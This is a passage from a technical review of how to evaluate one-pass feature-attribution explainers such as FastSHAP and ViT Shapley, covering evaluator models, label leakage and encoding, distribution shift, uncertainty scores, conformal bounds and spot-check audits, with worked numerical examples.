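Covert and colleagues avoid most of this problem in ViT Shapley, their one-pass explainer for vision transformers. They draw the number of kept patches uniformly between 0 and 196, then pick that many patches at random. FastSHAP's surrogate model, which supplies the value function, instead samples its training masks with KernelSHAP's weights. These weights favor very small and very large subsets because they appear most often in the explainer's training. The table gives the share of training masks at three sizes.

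| Regions kept out of 196 | Each kept with probability 0.5 | Uniform size | KernelSHAP's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 98 | 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

All three schemes have the same theoretical optimum but divide a limited training budget differently. Uniform sampling suits a curve that runs from the empty image to the full one, because each size gets equal weight in both training and testing. It provides about 11 times fewer examples at the midpoint than independent sampling, but this matters less than independent sampling's lack of examples at the ends. Large contiguous holes remain rare except when few patches are visible, so mask shape still needs a separate check.

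Covert and colleagues remove patches by blocking the transformer's attention to them. They compared this with other removal methods by deleting random patches and measuring how far the prediction moved from the whole-image prediction. Most methods did well with fewer than 25% of the patches missing. As more patches were removed, predictions from models without masked fine-tuning moved further from the whole-image prediction, while fine-tuned models did best at every size. After fine-tuning, blocking attention and setting patches to zero worked about equally well, so the training seems to matter more than the choice of replacement.

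Two related approaches fine-tune the explained model instead of building a separate one. F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2024) fine-tunes it on inputs with a limited share randomly removed and applies the same limit during testing. If an explanation marks more features than the limit allows, the test removes a random subset of them. This keeps test inputs within the range used in training, but it measures importance only for inputs close to complete. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune language models on texts with anything from none to all of the tokens masked, which is similar to uniform size sampling. The fine-tuned model is also the one people use, so no second model can disagree with it. This approach doesn't help with a deployed model that has to stay unchanged.

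### Checking an evaluator model

Even with well-chosen masks, one network has to represent a different conditional distribution for every subset of features. To test whether EVAL-X can do this, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate models on each synthetic dataset, one per subset, and used them as the ground truth. The table shows the AUROC on the first dataset, where the differences were largest.

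| Method | EVAL-X | Single-subset models | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.024 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.011 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.017 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.027 |

REAL-X keeps its lead, but L2X and INVASE swap ranks, so Jethani and colleagues' conclusion that the trend among the methods stays the same is only partly true. The shortfall also varies by up to 0.016 between methods, so a difference of 0.01 between two explainers on this dataset could come entirely from EVAL-X. On the other two datasets, the shortfall was at most 0.005.

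For images, a researcher can train single-subset models on a sample of masks, such as one scattered and one solid mask at each of 5%, 20%, 50% and 95% of pixels kept. Each mask must be the same for every image, so that it cannot encode anything about a particular image. If the evaluator model trails the single-subset models by more on solid masks than on scattered ones, it will underrate explainers whose compact maps leave only a solid region in an insertion test. These eight training runs can be reused for every explainer, whereas ROAR needs 25 runs per explainer.

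Comparing evaluator models by validation loss takes less compute. For an evaluator model trained on outputs, the loss minus the best possible loss equals the average KL divergence from the ideal output to the actual one. The best possible loss is unknown, but as with the Shapley loss, it cancels when one evaluator model's loss is subtracted from another's on the same inputs and masks. Plotting their losses against the number of kept features shows where each one is weak.

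The evaluator model may also disagree with the explained model on whole inputs. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, check that their evaluator model performs as well as the original on the full set of features. Equal accuracy is a weak test of agreement, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of the inputs. A better test measures how often the two models predict the same class and how far apart their probabilities are. If the inclusion curve records agreement with the original classifier, its last point shows how often the two models predict the same class on whole images. If that point is 0.93, the evaluator model predicts a different class for 7% of the images even with nothing removed, and a researcher should report the results with and without those images.

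Evaluation can also fail when the same surrogate model is used to train an explainer and then to score it. The explainer may have learned to exploit that model's errors, and then its high score wouldn't transfer to another evaluator model. Covert and colleagues' main deletion and insertion results have this weakness. On Imagenette, ViT Shapley had a deletion area of 0.691, compared with 0.860 for RISE, but the model that scored them had also supplied ViT Shapley's training signal.

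They therefore repeated a version of the test with a separate evaluator model trained on labels, and ViT Shapley still performed best. When they retrained a classifier on the masked images, several other methods did better than ViT Shapley on deletion, probably because the positions of ViT Shapley's deleted patches revealed the object's location. After they also withheld the patch positions from the retrained classifier, ViT Shapley again caused the fastest drop in accuracy when few patches were missing.

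A test of how much faithfulness is lost through amortization should use one surrogate model for both the one-pass explainer and the sampler, and a second model to score their explanations. The second model should be trained with its own random seed and masks, and preferably have a different architecture. If the measured loss of faithfulness changes when the two models swap roles, the difference shows how much the measurement depends on one model's errors. A small distance to a converged reference can't show this dependence. For example, ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 model evaluations, but that accuracy is relative to Shapley values computed from the surrogate model.

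### Label leakage in class-dependent explanations

Most explainers produce a separate set of scores for each class, so someone has to choose which class to explain. Jethani and colleagues show in *Don't be fooled* that explaining the true class can reveal the label. An explanation for a class ranks the evidence against that class last, so its top features make the class appear more likely than it is. In their example, a patient's discharge summary supports a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves "denies" out of "pt denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

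Suppose a patient's full record gives a 60% chance of readmission, while some features alone give 90% and others give 20%. The table shows the expected log-likelihood of the true outcome under three ways of choosing features, where higher is better.

| Features the evaluator model receives | Calculation | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 | −0.67 |
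| Evidence for the true outcome | 0.6 log 0.9 + 0.4 log 0.8 | −0.15 |
| Evidence for the predicted outcome | 0.6 log 0.9 + 0.4 log 0.1 | −0.98 |

Evidence for the true outcome scores better than the full record, which is possible only with access to the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that no explanation computed from the input alone can beat the full input on average, so evidence for the predicted outcome has no such advantage. But it can still mislead a reader about a particular patient, whose chance of readmission here appears to be 90% instead of 60%.

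This problem affects SHAP and LIME as much as FastSHAP, so running a per-input method for longer won't remove it. On heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, many class-dependent methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it when they explained the true label. Label leakage could cause this, but so could errors in the evaluator model. To separate the two causes, Jethani and colleagues used explanations that cannot leak the label on average. Any gain these explanations showed over the full input must come from the evaluator model, and it was smaller than the gain for the class-dependent methods.

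Those explanations come from SHAP-KL, which computes Shapley values for a different value function:

v(S) = −KL(output on the full input, output with only S kept).

A feature gets credit for bringing the whole set of class probabilities closer to the original, regardless of which class it makes more likely. FastSHAP-KL is the one-pass version of this method. Together with the class-dependent pair, SHAP-S (SHAP with a surrogate model) and FastSHAP, this gives two matched pairs for measuring how much faithfulness amortization loses. The numbers below are the area under each SHAP method's log-likelihood inclusion curve minus the area for its one-pass version, with the class-dependent methods explaining the predicted class. Positive numbers mean the one-pass explainer did worse.

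| Data | Class-dependent pair | KL pair |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.228 | −0.196 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.013 | 0.016 |

On the retinal photographs, amortization looks harmful in one pair and helpful in the other, and both differences are far larger than the confidence intervals. The two pairs use the same data and the same kind of evaluation, so the effect measured for one value function may not hold for another. On discharge summaries, the amortized explainers did slightly worse in both pairs. On heart recordings, the confidence intervals overlap.

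A researcher can prevent the leak by explaining the predicted class, as in the deletion tests described earlier. Covert and colleagues average their ViT Shapley areas for the true class, so those areas could include some leakage.

### Detecting encoding in any explanation

Encoding needs a definition that covers more than joint training, and *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives one. An explanation is encoding if, for a nonzero share of inputs, the probability of the label given the values of the kept features differs from its probability given both those values and the fact that the explainer chose to keep them. For example, an explainer that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it is not would be encoding, because the choice of feature helps predict pneumonia even though neither value does.

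Their test case has three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explainer that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 is encoding, because it hides c, which determines whether the label depends on a or b. Given a = 1 alone, the label is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The table gives the scores from an ideal evaluator model.

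| Features shown | Encoding? | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | 50% | −0.69 |
| All three | No | 90% | −0.33 |

Among explanations that show one feature, the encoding explanation scores best. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible log-likelihood under EVAL-X is always non-encoding, but the table shows that this guarantee can fail when the number of features is limited. One-pass and per-input explanations usually have such a limit because people want short explanations. ROAR does worse, giving the encoding explanation a perfect score.

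The proof is about log-likelihood, but Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC when they reported that simple schemes for encoding the label get optimal scores from EVAL-X. This difference helps explain why their result seems to contradict the proof. In the coin example, the accuracy column has the same 90% for encoding as for showing everything, and the missing information shows up only in the log-likelihood. Researchers using evaluator models should report log-likelihoods, because high accuracy alone doesn't rule out encoding.

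Researchers can test for encoding by comparing the evaluator model's confidence with its accuracy, first on the explainer's masks and then on random masks of the same size. In the previous example, when the explainer shows a or b, the evaluator model gives its prediction a probability of 0.7, but the prediction is right 90% of the time. Without encoding, an ideal evaluator model would be right as often as its probabilities imply. If the evaluator model is underconfident only on the explainer's masks, encoding is a likely cause, although unfamiliar mask shapes could also contribute.

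Puli and colleagues measure encoding as the mutual information between the label and the choice of mask, given the kept values. This quantity is zero exactly when there is no encoding, and is about 0.10 nats for the encoding explanation above. Their evaluation method, STRIPE-X, provably ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with encoding. They used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

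That guarantee is stricter than many users would want. An explainer that highlights the same corner pixel in every image doesn't encode anything, so STRIPE-X must rank it above an explainer that finds nearly all the relevant evidence but occasionally omits a branch feature. A comparison between a one-pass explainer and a sampler is more informative if it reports the amount of encoding beside the log-likelihood for each.

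## Distribution shift and failures on individual inputs

Surrogates, evaluator models and one-pass explainers all learn from a particular dataset. People may later use them on inputs that differ from that dataset, or on a new version of the explained model. Researchers call such changes distribution shift.

A per-input explainer runs the explained model on masked copies of each new input, so even under distribution shift its scores depend on how the model handles that input. A one-pass explainer runs the explained model at most twice, to correct the sum of its scores. The rest of its output comes from patterns it learned in training, which may not hold for shifted inputs.

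### Three kinds of shift

Inputs can change while the explained model stays the same, for example when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. A sampler may need more model evaluations on the new images but still converges to their Shapley values, while the one-pass explainer has to extrapolate from its training images.

The explained model can also change while the inputs stay the same, for example through fine-tuning. Suppose an update to the three-feature model swaps the roles of features 1 and 2. On its own, feature 1 now gives an output of 0.2 and feature 2 gives 0.4, so the Shapley values change from (0.55, 0.35, 0) to (0.35, 0.55, 0). The one-pass explainer still outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.05), and its squared error rises from 0.015 to 0.035. The model's outputs for the full and empty inputs are still 0.9 and 0, so neither the prediction nor the sum of the scores reveals the larger error.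 Explainers such as DiffMask, which take the model's internal states as input, can change their scores after an update, but they were trained on the old states, so the new scores may be wrong.

Finally, the input format can change, for example when a sensor grid becomes finer. A sampler can solve the resulting game, which has more players, from scratch. A standard one-pass explainer has one output for each feature of the old format, so it may not run.

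### Measuring the effect of shift

An evaluator should compute new reference explanations for the shifted inputs and then compare the gaps:

effect of shift = average gap on shifted inputs − average gap on familiar inputs.

If the reference for a clean photograph were reused for an altered version, a real change in what the model depends on would be counted as an explainer error. Raw losses can also mislead, as in this hypothetical comparison of photographs with and without added fog.

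| | Clean | Foggy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the one-pass explainer | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Loss of the reference | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Gap | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

Half of the increase in the one-pass explainer's loss also occurs with exact Shapley values, because the features interact more strongly in the foggy images. Only the other half occurs because the shift widens the amortization gap.

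Squared error also depends on the size of the scores. If fog makes the model less confident and halves every Shapley value, an explainer whose output also halves will have a quarter of its former squared error but the same relative error. The evaluator should therefore also report the error relative to the size of the reference.

Some shifted inputs are harder for any one-pass explainer, even one trained on them. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the evaluator can train a second explainer on shifted inputs and compare it with the original on the same test inputs.

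To test the explainer on an updated model, the evaluator keeps the inputs fixed and computes the references from the new version. The evaluator should also measure how much the references changed. If they barely changed, a small error doesn't show that the explainer stays accurate when the model is updated.

### When the surrogate is out of date

The reference can also be out of date. If the value function comes from a surrogate model trained on old data, a sampler that uses it will converge to that surrogate's Shapley values, and running more evaluations won't fix this. An evaluator model trained on old data has the same problem.

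The earlier example with two identical columns, of which the model uses only the first, shows how this can hide a failure. Under the conditional rule, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) because each column determines the other. Suppose the columns become independent in new data. For an input on which they happen to agree, the correct values become (1, 0), although neither the input nor the model has changed. The old surrogate still infers the first column from the second, so both the sampler and the one-pass explainer output (0.5, 0.5). The measured gap between the two explanations is zero, but each has a squared error of 0.5.

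Training a new surrogate on shifted inputs reveals the problem. This needs no labels, only the explained model's outputs on whole inputs. The evaluator can then compare three distances:

- **From the one-pass output to the old surrogate's reference:** the error due to amortization alone.
- **From the old surrogate's reference to the new one's:** the effect of the outdated surrogate.
- **From the one-pass output to the new surrogate's reference:** the total error that a user faces.

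In the two-column example, the squared distances are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. For deletion and insertion curves, the evaluator should likewise score both explanations with an old and a new evaluator model. A value function that sets removed features to a fixed value has no learned part, so it avoids the problem, but it introduces the distortions described earlier.

### Evidence from unseen resolutions

There is little evidence on the size of these effects. Covert and colleagues tested stochastic amortization on unseen inputs, but these came from the same source as the training data, so the test measured ordinary generalization.

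*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of resolution. It explains neural operators, which are networks that accept inputs of any resolution and predict physical processes, such as how heat will spread from an initial temperature map. OperatorSHAP uses FastSHAP's loss but outputs a score per unit of area, and adding up this density over a grid cell gives the cell's Shapley value. A region with a total score of 0.4 might have four cells scoring 0.1 each on a coarse grid, or sixteen cells scoring 0.025 each on a finer one.

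Stiller and colleagues trained some explainers on all resolutions and others with one resolution left out. The table gives the median relative error on that resolution, over 30 test inputs and three output locations per input. A relative error of 1 means the error is as large as the reference explanation.

| Equation and grid | Resolution included in training | Resolution left out |
|---|---|---|
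| Burgers (one-dimensional flow), 256 points | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Burgers, 1,024 points | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Heat, 16 × 16 cells | 0.129 | 0.203 |
| Heat, 32 × 32 cells | 0.391 | 0.763 |

For the Burgers equation, leaving a resolution out of training made no difference. For the heat equation, the error rose moderately on the 16 × 16 grid, which lies between two training resolutions, and almost doubled on the 32 × 32 grid, which is finer than any grid left in training. One component of the network was also smaller in that last run, which may account for part of the increase.

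The heat results also show why a second explainer is useful as a control. The 32 × 32 grid is harder even for an explainer trained on it, which has an error of 0.391, so comparing 0.763 with the 0.129 on the coarser grid would overstate the effect of unfamiliarity.

Despite the failure, a separate faithfulness measure fell only from 1.000 to 0.998 on the 32 × 32 heat grid. This measure is the R² (1 is perfect) for predicting the model's output on 10,000 random sets of kept cells from sums of the cells' saliency scores. Errors on individual cells tend to cancel in sums over many cells. If the scores were spread evenly over 1,024 cells, even a relative error of 0.76 would lower R² by only about 0.0002.

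The sampling methods did worse on that grid when limited to few model evaluations. With 2,048 evaluations, KernelSHAP had a relative error of 13.7, and RegressionMSR, a newer sampler, had a relative error of 1.3. The reference took 300,000 evaluations. Querying the model on each new input therefore protects a sampler from shift only if the sampler can make enough queries.

These experiments used simulated physics and set masked cells to zero, so they needed no surrogate. They don't show how a one-pass explainer handles corrupted photographs, a new text domain or a fine-tuned model. Model updates also make amortization less worthwhile. OperatorSHAP had to produce between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations to save as much computation as its training used, depending on the equation and the sampler it replaced. As Stiller and colleagues acknowledge, few people outside industry need that many before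 the model changes.

### Predicting which explanations are wrong

One-pass explainers can also fail on familiar kinds of input. In one OperatorSHAP test, on a diffusion problem with 32 grid points, the median R² was 0.926, but a quarter of the explanations scored 0.486 or lower. The lower quartile for KernelSHAP was 0.962.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, propose finding the inputs that a one-pass explainer handles badly and spending extra computation only on those. They use two uncertainty scores:

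- **Ensemble disagreement:** Train the explainer 20 times with different random seeds. For each input, compute the variance of every feature's score across the 20 networks, and average over features.
- **Learned error predictor:** Train one small network to predict the squared distance between the one-pass explanation and a sampled one. This avoids training and running 20 explainers.

The user then chooses the coverage α, the share of inputs that keep their one-pass explanation. The threshold is the α-quantile of uncertainty on the calibration inputs, and inputs above it get extra sampling. If sampling takes n model evaluations and the one-pass explainer counts as one, the average number of evaluations per input is 1 + (1 − α)n. Twelve orderings of 12 features take 145 evaluations, so 80% coverage takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 145 = 30 evaluations per input.

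The method was tested on 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets: census incomes (Adult), the popularity of news articles (News), Yelp reviews, and toxic or harmless statements (Toxigen). The reference was KernelSHAP, run to convergence on the tabular data and with about 8,000 evaluations on text. The table gives mean squared errors, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | All inputs | Most trusted half | Other half |
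|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the untrusted half had about eight times the error of the trusted half. On News the ratio was only 1.6, so a user would gain little from selecting the trusted half. The final version of the paper also gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and the actual error.

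| Dataset | Ensemble disagreement | Learned error predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| News | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Toxigen | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The learned predictor did better than the ensemble on three datasets and also needs less computation. On News it did much worse, and an evaluator cannot know this in advance without reference explanations.

"Trusted" is a relative term here, since the trusted half of the Yelp reviews had five times the average error of all Adult inputs. On Yelp, the one-pass explainer's average rank correlation with the reference was only about 0.2, so many explanations below the threshold probably still ranked the words badly. A threshold can sort explanations by quality, but someone has to decide separately what quality is good enough.

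A low squared error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If the reference is (0.02, 0.01, 0) and the one-pass output is (0, 0.01, 0.02), the squared error is 0.0008, but the order is reversed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that even selecting inputs by their true squared error did not always pick those with the best rankings. Part of the error predictor's success on Toxigen may come from recognizing texts with large scores, since large scores leave more room for large errors. An evaluator who cares about rankings can train the predictor on rank correlation instead.

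### Mixing the two explanations

For inputs above the threshold, the obvious remedy is to discard the one-pass explanation and use the sampled one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine them instead. If â is the one-pass explanation and m the sampled one, the user gets

w·â + (1 − w)·m.

They group the calibration inputs by uncertainty and choose one weight w for each group. A second, independent sampled explanation m′ stands in for the exact one. The difference between the mix and m′ is (m − m′) − w(m − â), so its squared length, added up over the group, is a quadratic function of w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

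w = Σ (m − m′)·(m − â) / Σ ‖m − â‖²,

where the sums run over the inputs in the group. The numerator multiplies the two differences feature by feature and adds up the products. If m and m′ were the same run, the numerator would be zero and the formula would always discard the one-pass explanation, so the two runs must be independent.

Suppose an unbiased sampler has expected squared error σ² and a one-pass explainer has squared error b. For a large group, the weight on the one-pass output tends to σ²/(σ² + b), and the mix has an expected squared error of σ²b/(σ² + b), which is always less than both σ² and b. In the original three-feature game, sampling three orderings gives an expected squared error of 0.015, the same as that of the one-pass output (0.45, 0.40, 0.05). The best weight is then 0.5, and the mix has an expected squared error of 0.0075. With a single ordering, σ² is 0.045, the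 best weight rises to 0.75, and the mix's error is 0.011.

Results on real datasets followed the same pattern. On News and Toxigen, low-compute sampling was less accurate than one pass, so replacing uncertain one-pass explanations with sampled ones increased the average error, while mixing the two reduced it. The News sampler used only 32 model evaluations to estimate 58 feature scores, which helps explain its poor accuracy. On Adult and Yelp, sampling was more accurate than one pass, and mixing the two was more accurate still.

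Mixed explanations helped most where the one-pass explainer did worst. When 20% of Yelp reviews got a mixed explanation, the error on the worst 5% fell by about 30%, and the average rank correlation over all reviews rose from 0.2 to more than 0.3. With mixing, the worst 4% of explanations had a higher rank correlation than the worst 10% of the original one-pass explanations. But on Toxigen, the worst explanations appear to have had rank correlations of about zero or below even with mixing, which is no better than a random ranking.

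Mixing also improved results on a faithfulness test. When 60% of Yelp reviews received mixed explanations, removing up to 30% of the words in ranked order lowered the classifier's accuracy almost as fast as it did with the reference explanations.

### Where the uncertainty scores fail

Monteiro Paes and colleagues took their training, calibration and test inputs from the same datasets, so their results don't show how reliable the scores are under distribution shift. The scores would probably be less reliable.

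Like the explainer, the error predictor has to extrapolate on inputs unlike its training data, so such an input could get both a wrong explanation and a low predicted error. The predictor also trains on the same inputs as the explainer, where the explainer's errors tend to be smaller than on new inputs, so it may underestimate the error even without distribution shift.

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Their average squared error equals their variance plus the squared error of their mean explanation, and disagreement measures only the variance. If all 20 networks output (0.45, 0.40, 0.05), disagreement is zero even though each has a squared error of 0.015. Biased training labels would have this effect, since every network would learn the same bias.

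Both uncertainty scores fail most clearly when the explained model is updated. For explainers that take only the input, neither score queries that model. After the update that swaps features 1 and 2, the one-pass explainer's error more than doubles, but both scores are unchanged. The text explainers in these experiments use the explained model's word representations, so their scores could change after an update, but not necessarily in the right direction.

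Distribution shift also makes the mixing weights outdated. In the example with three orderings, the weight is 0.5 because both explanations have a squared error of 0.015. If shift raises the one-pass error to 0.10, keeping that weight gives a mixed error of 0.029, almost twice the 0.015 from sampling alone.

The threshold can still help detect a shift. If 20% of calibration inputs exceeded it and 50% of this week's inputs do, the inputs have probably changed. But if the share stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the explanations are still accurate.

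Attempts to estimate the uncertainty of one-pass explanations go back at least to CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019). It trains an ensemble of networks, each on a different resample of the data, to get an interval around each feature's score. These intervals capture some of the uncertainty from limited data, but the networks can still share an error.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use an explainer's errors on calibration inputs to set a probabilistic bound on its error for a new input. With reference explanations for 99 calibration inputs, an evaluator can sort the explainer's errors and take the 90th smallest. If the next input comes from the same source, the explainer's error on it will be no larger than that value with at least 90% probability.

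*Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to fast approximations of explanation scores. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) presents a method that predicts an interval for how similar an approximated explanation is to the true Shapley values, so that users can reject doubtful explanations. The method also estimates how difficult each input is to explain, which can make the intervals narrower on easy inputs.

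For images, reference explanations are often too expensive. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, calibrate against the classifier's predictions instead:

1. For each calibration image, find the highest score cutoff at which the pixels above it are enough to preserve the predicted class.
2. Choose a single cutoff that is no higher than this value for about 90% of the calibration images.
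3. In a new image, keep every pixel above that cutoff.

The kept region then contains a sufficient set of pixels with at least 90% probability, although the extra pixels could still change the classifier's answer. An explainer with random scores can get the same guarantee by keeping most of the image, so the size of the region distinguishes good explainers from bad ones. FastSHAP did best on both region size and preserved predictions in a comparison with KernelSHAP and three gradient methods on six datasets. Amortization therefore did not prevent good results, but a sufficient region may still omit evidence that the model used, as in the 8-counting task.

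Conformal guarantees also hold only on average over inputs. A 90% guarantee can hold despite failure on every input from a group that makes up 5% of the data. The calibration inputs must come from the same source as the new ones, so the guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift.

### Spot-checking explanations in use

None of these methods removes the need to compare some one-pass explanations with fresh queries to the current model. A workable audit has six steps:

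1. **Define a failure before looking at the results.** For example, an explanation might fail if its top feature is not among the reference's top three, or if its relative error exceeds 0.5. Measure the failure rate on familiar inputs.
2. **Check a random sample of the explanations that users receive.** Recompute each with a sampler run close to convergence. If the true failure rate were 5%, 59 random checks would find at least one failure with 95% probability. For a failure rate of 1%, it takes 299 checks.
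3. **Check extra inputs with high uncertainty scores, and weight the results.** Suppose 10% of inputs are above the threshold, and checks find failures in 20% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%, while pooling equal numbers of checks from both groups would give 10.5%.
4. **Sample important groups separately.** A clean result on 299 random inputs could easily miss a hospital that contributes 0.5% of the images, even if every explanation there is wrong.
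5. **Check the surrogate on the same inputs.** If its outputs on whole inputs differ from the explained model's, retrain it before computing new references.
6. **Return to per-input explanations after a model update** until a new round of checks passes. Do the same if the failure rate exceeds the chosen limit.

An alarm can also prompt an audit between scheduled ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes training a classifier to distinguish explanations of new inputs from explanations of old ones. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the way the model uses its features has probably changed. The method uses SHAP and LIME explanations, which query the model. With one-pass explanations, it could miss a model update, because an explainer that takes only the inputs would produce the same explanations before and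 after the update.

Judging an individual explanation requires a converged reference, but short sampling runs are enough to track the average error. For each audited input, the evaluator runs an unbiased sampler twice, independently, to get estimates m₁ and m₂. The product (â − m₁)·(â − m₂), summed over features, has an expected value equal to the squared error of â, because the two runs' random errors are independent and average to zero.

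In the original three-feature game, with one ordering per run, this product is 0.015 when both runs give feature 2 more credit than feature 1, 0.105 when both give it less, and −0.030 when they disagree. The first two cases each have probability 1/4 and the third has probability 1/2, so the average is 0.015, which is exactly the squared error of the one-pass output. A single product is a poor estimate of the error on its own input and can even be negative, but the average over thousands of inputs would show whether the error is rising, using two orderings per input.
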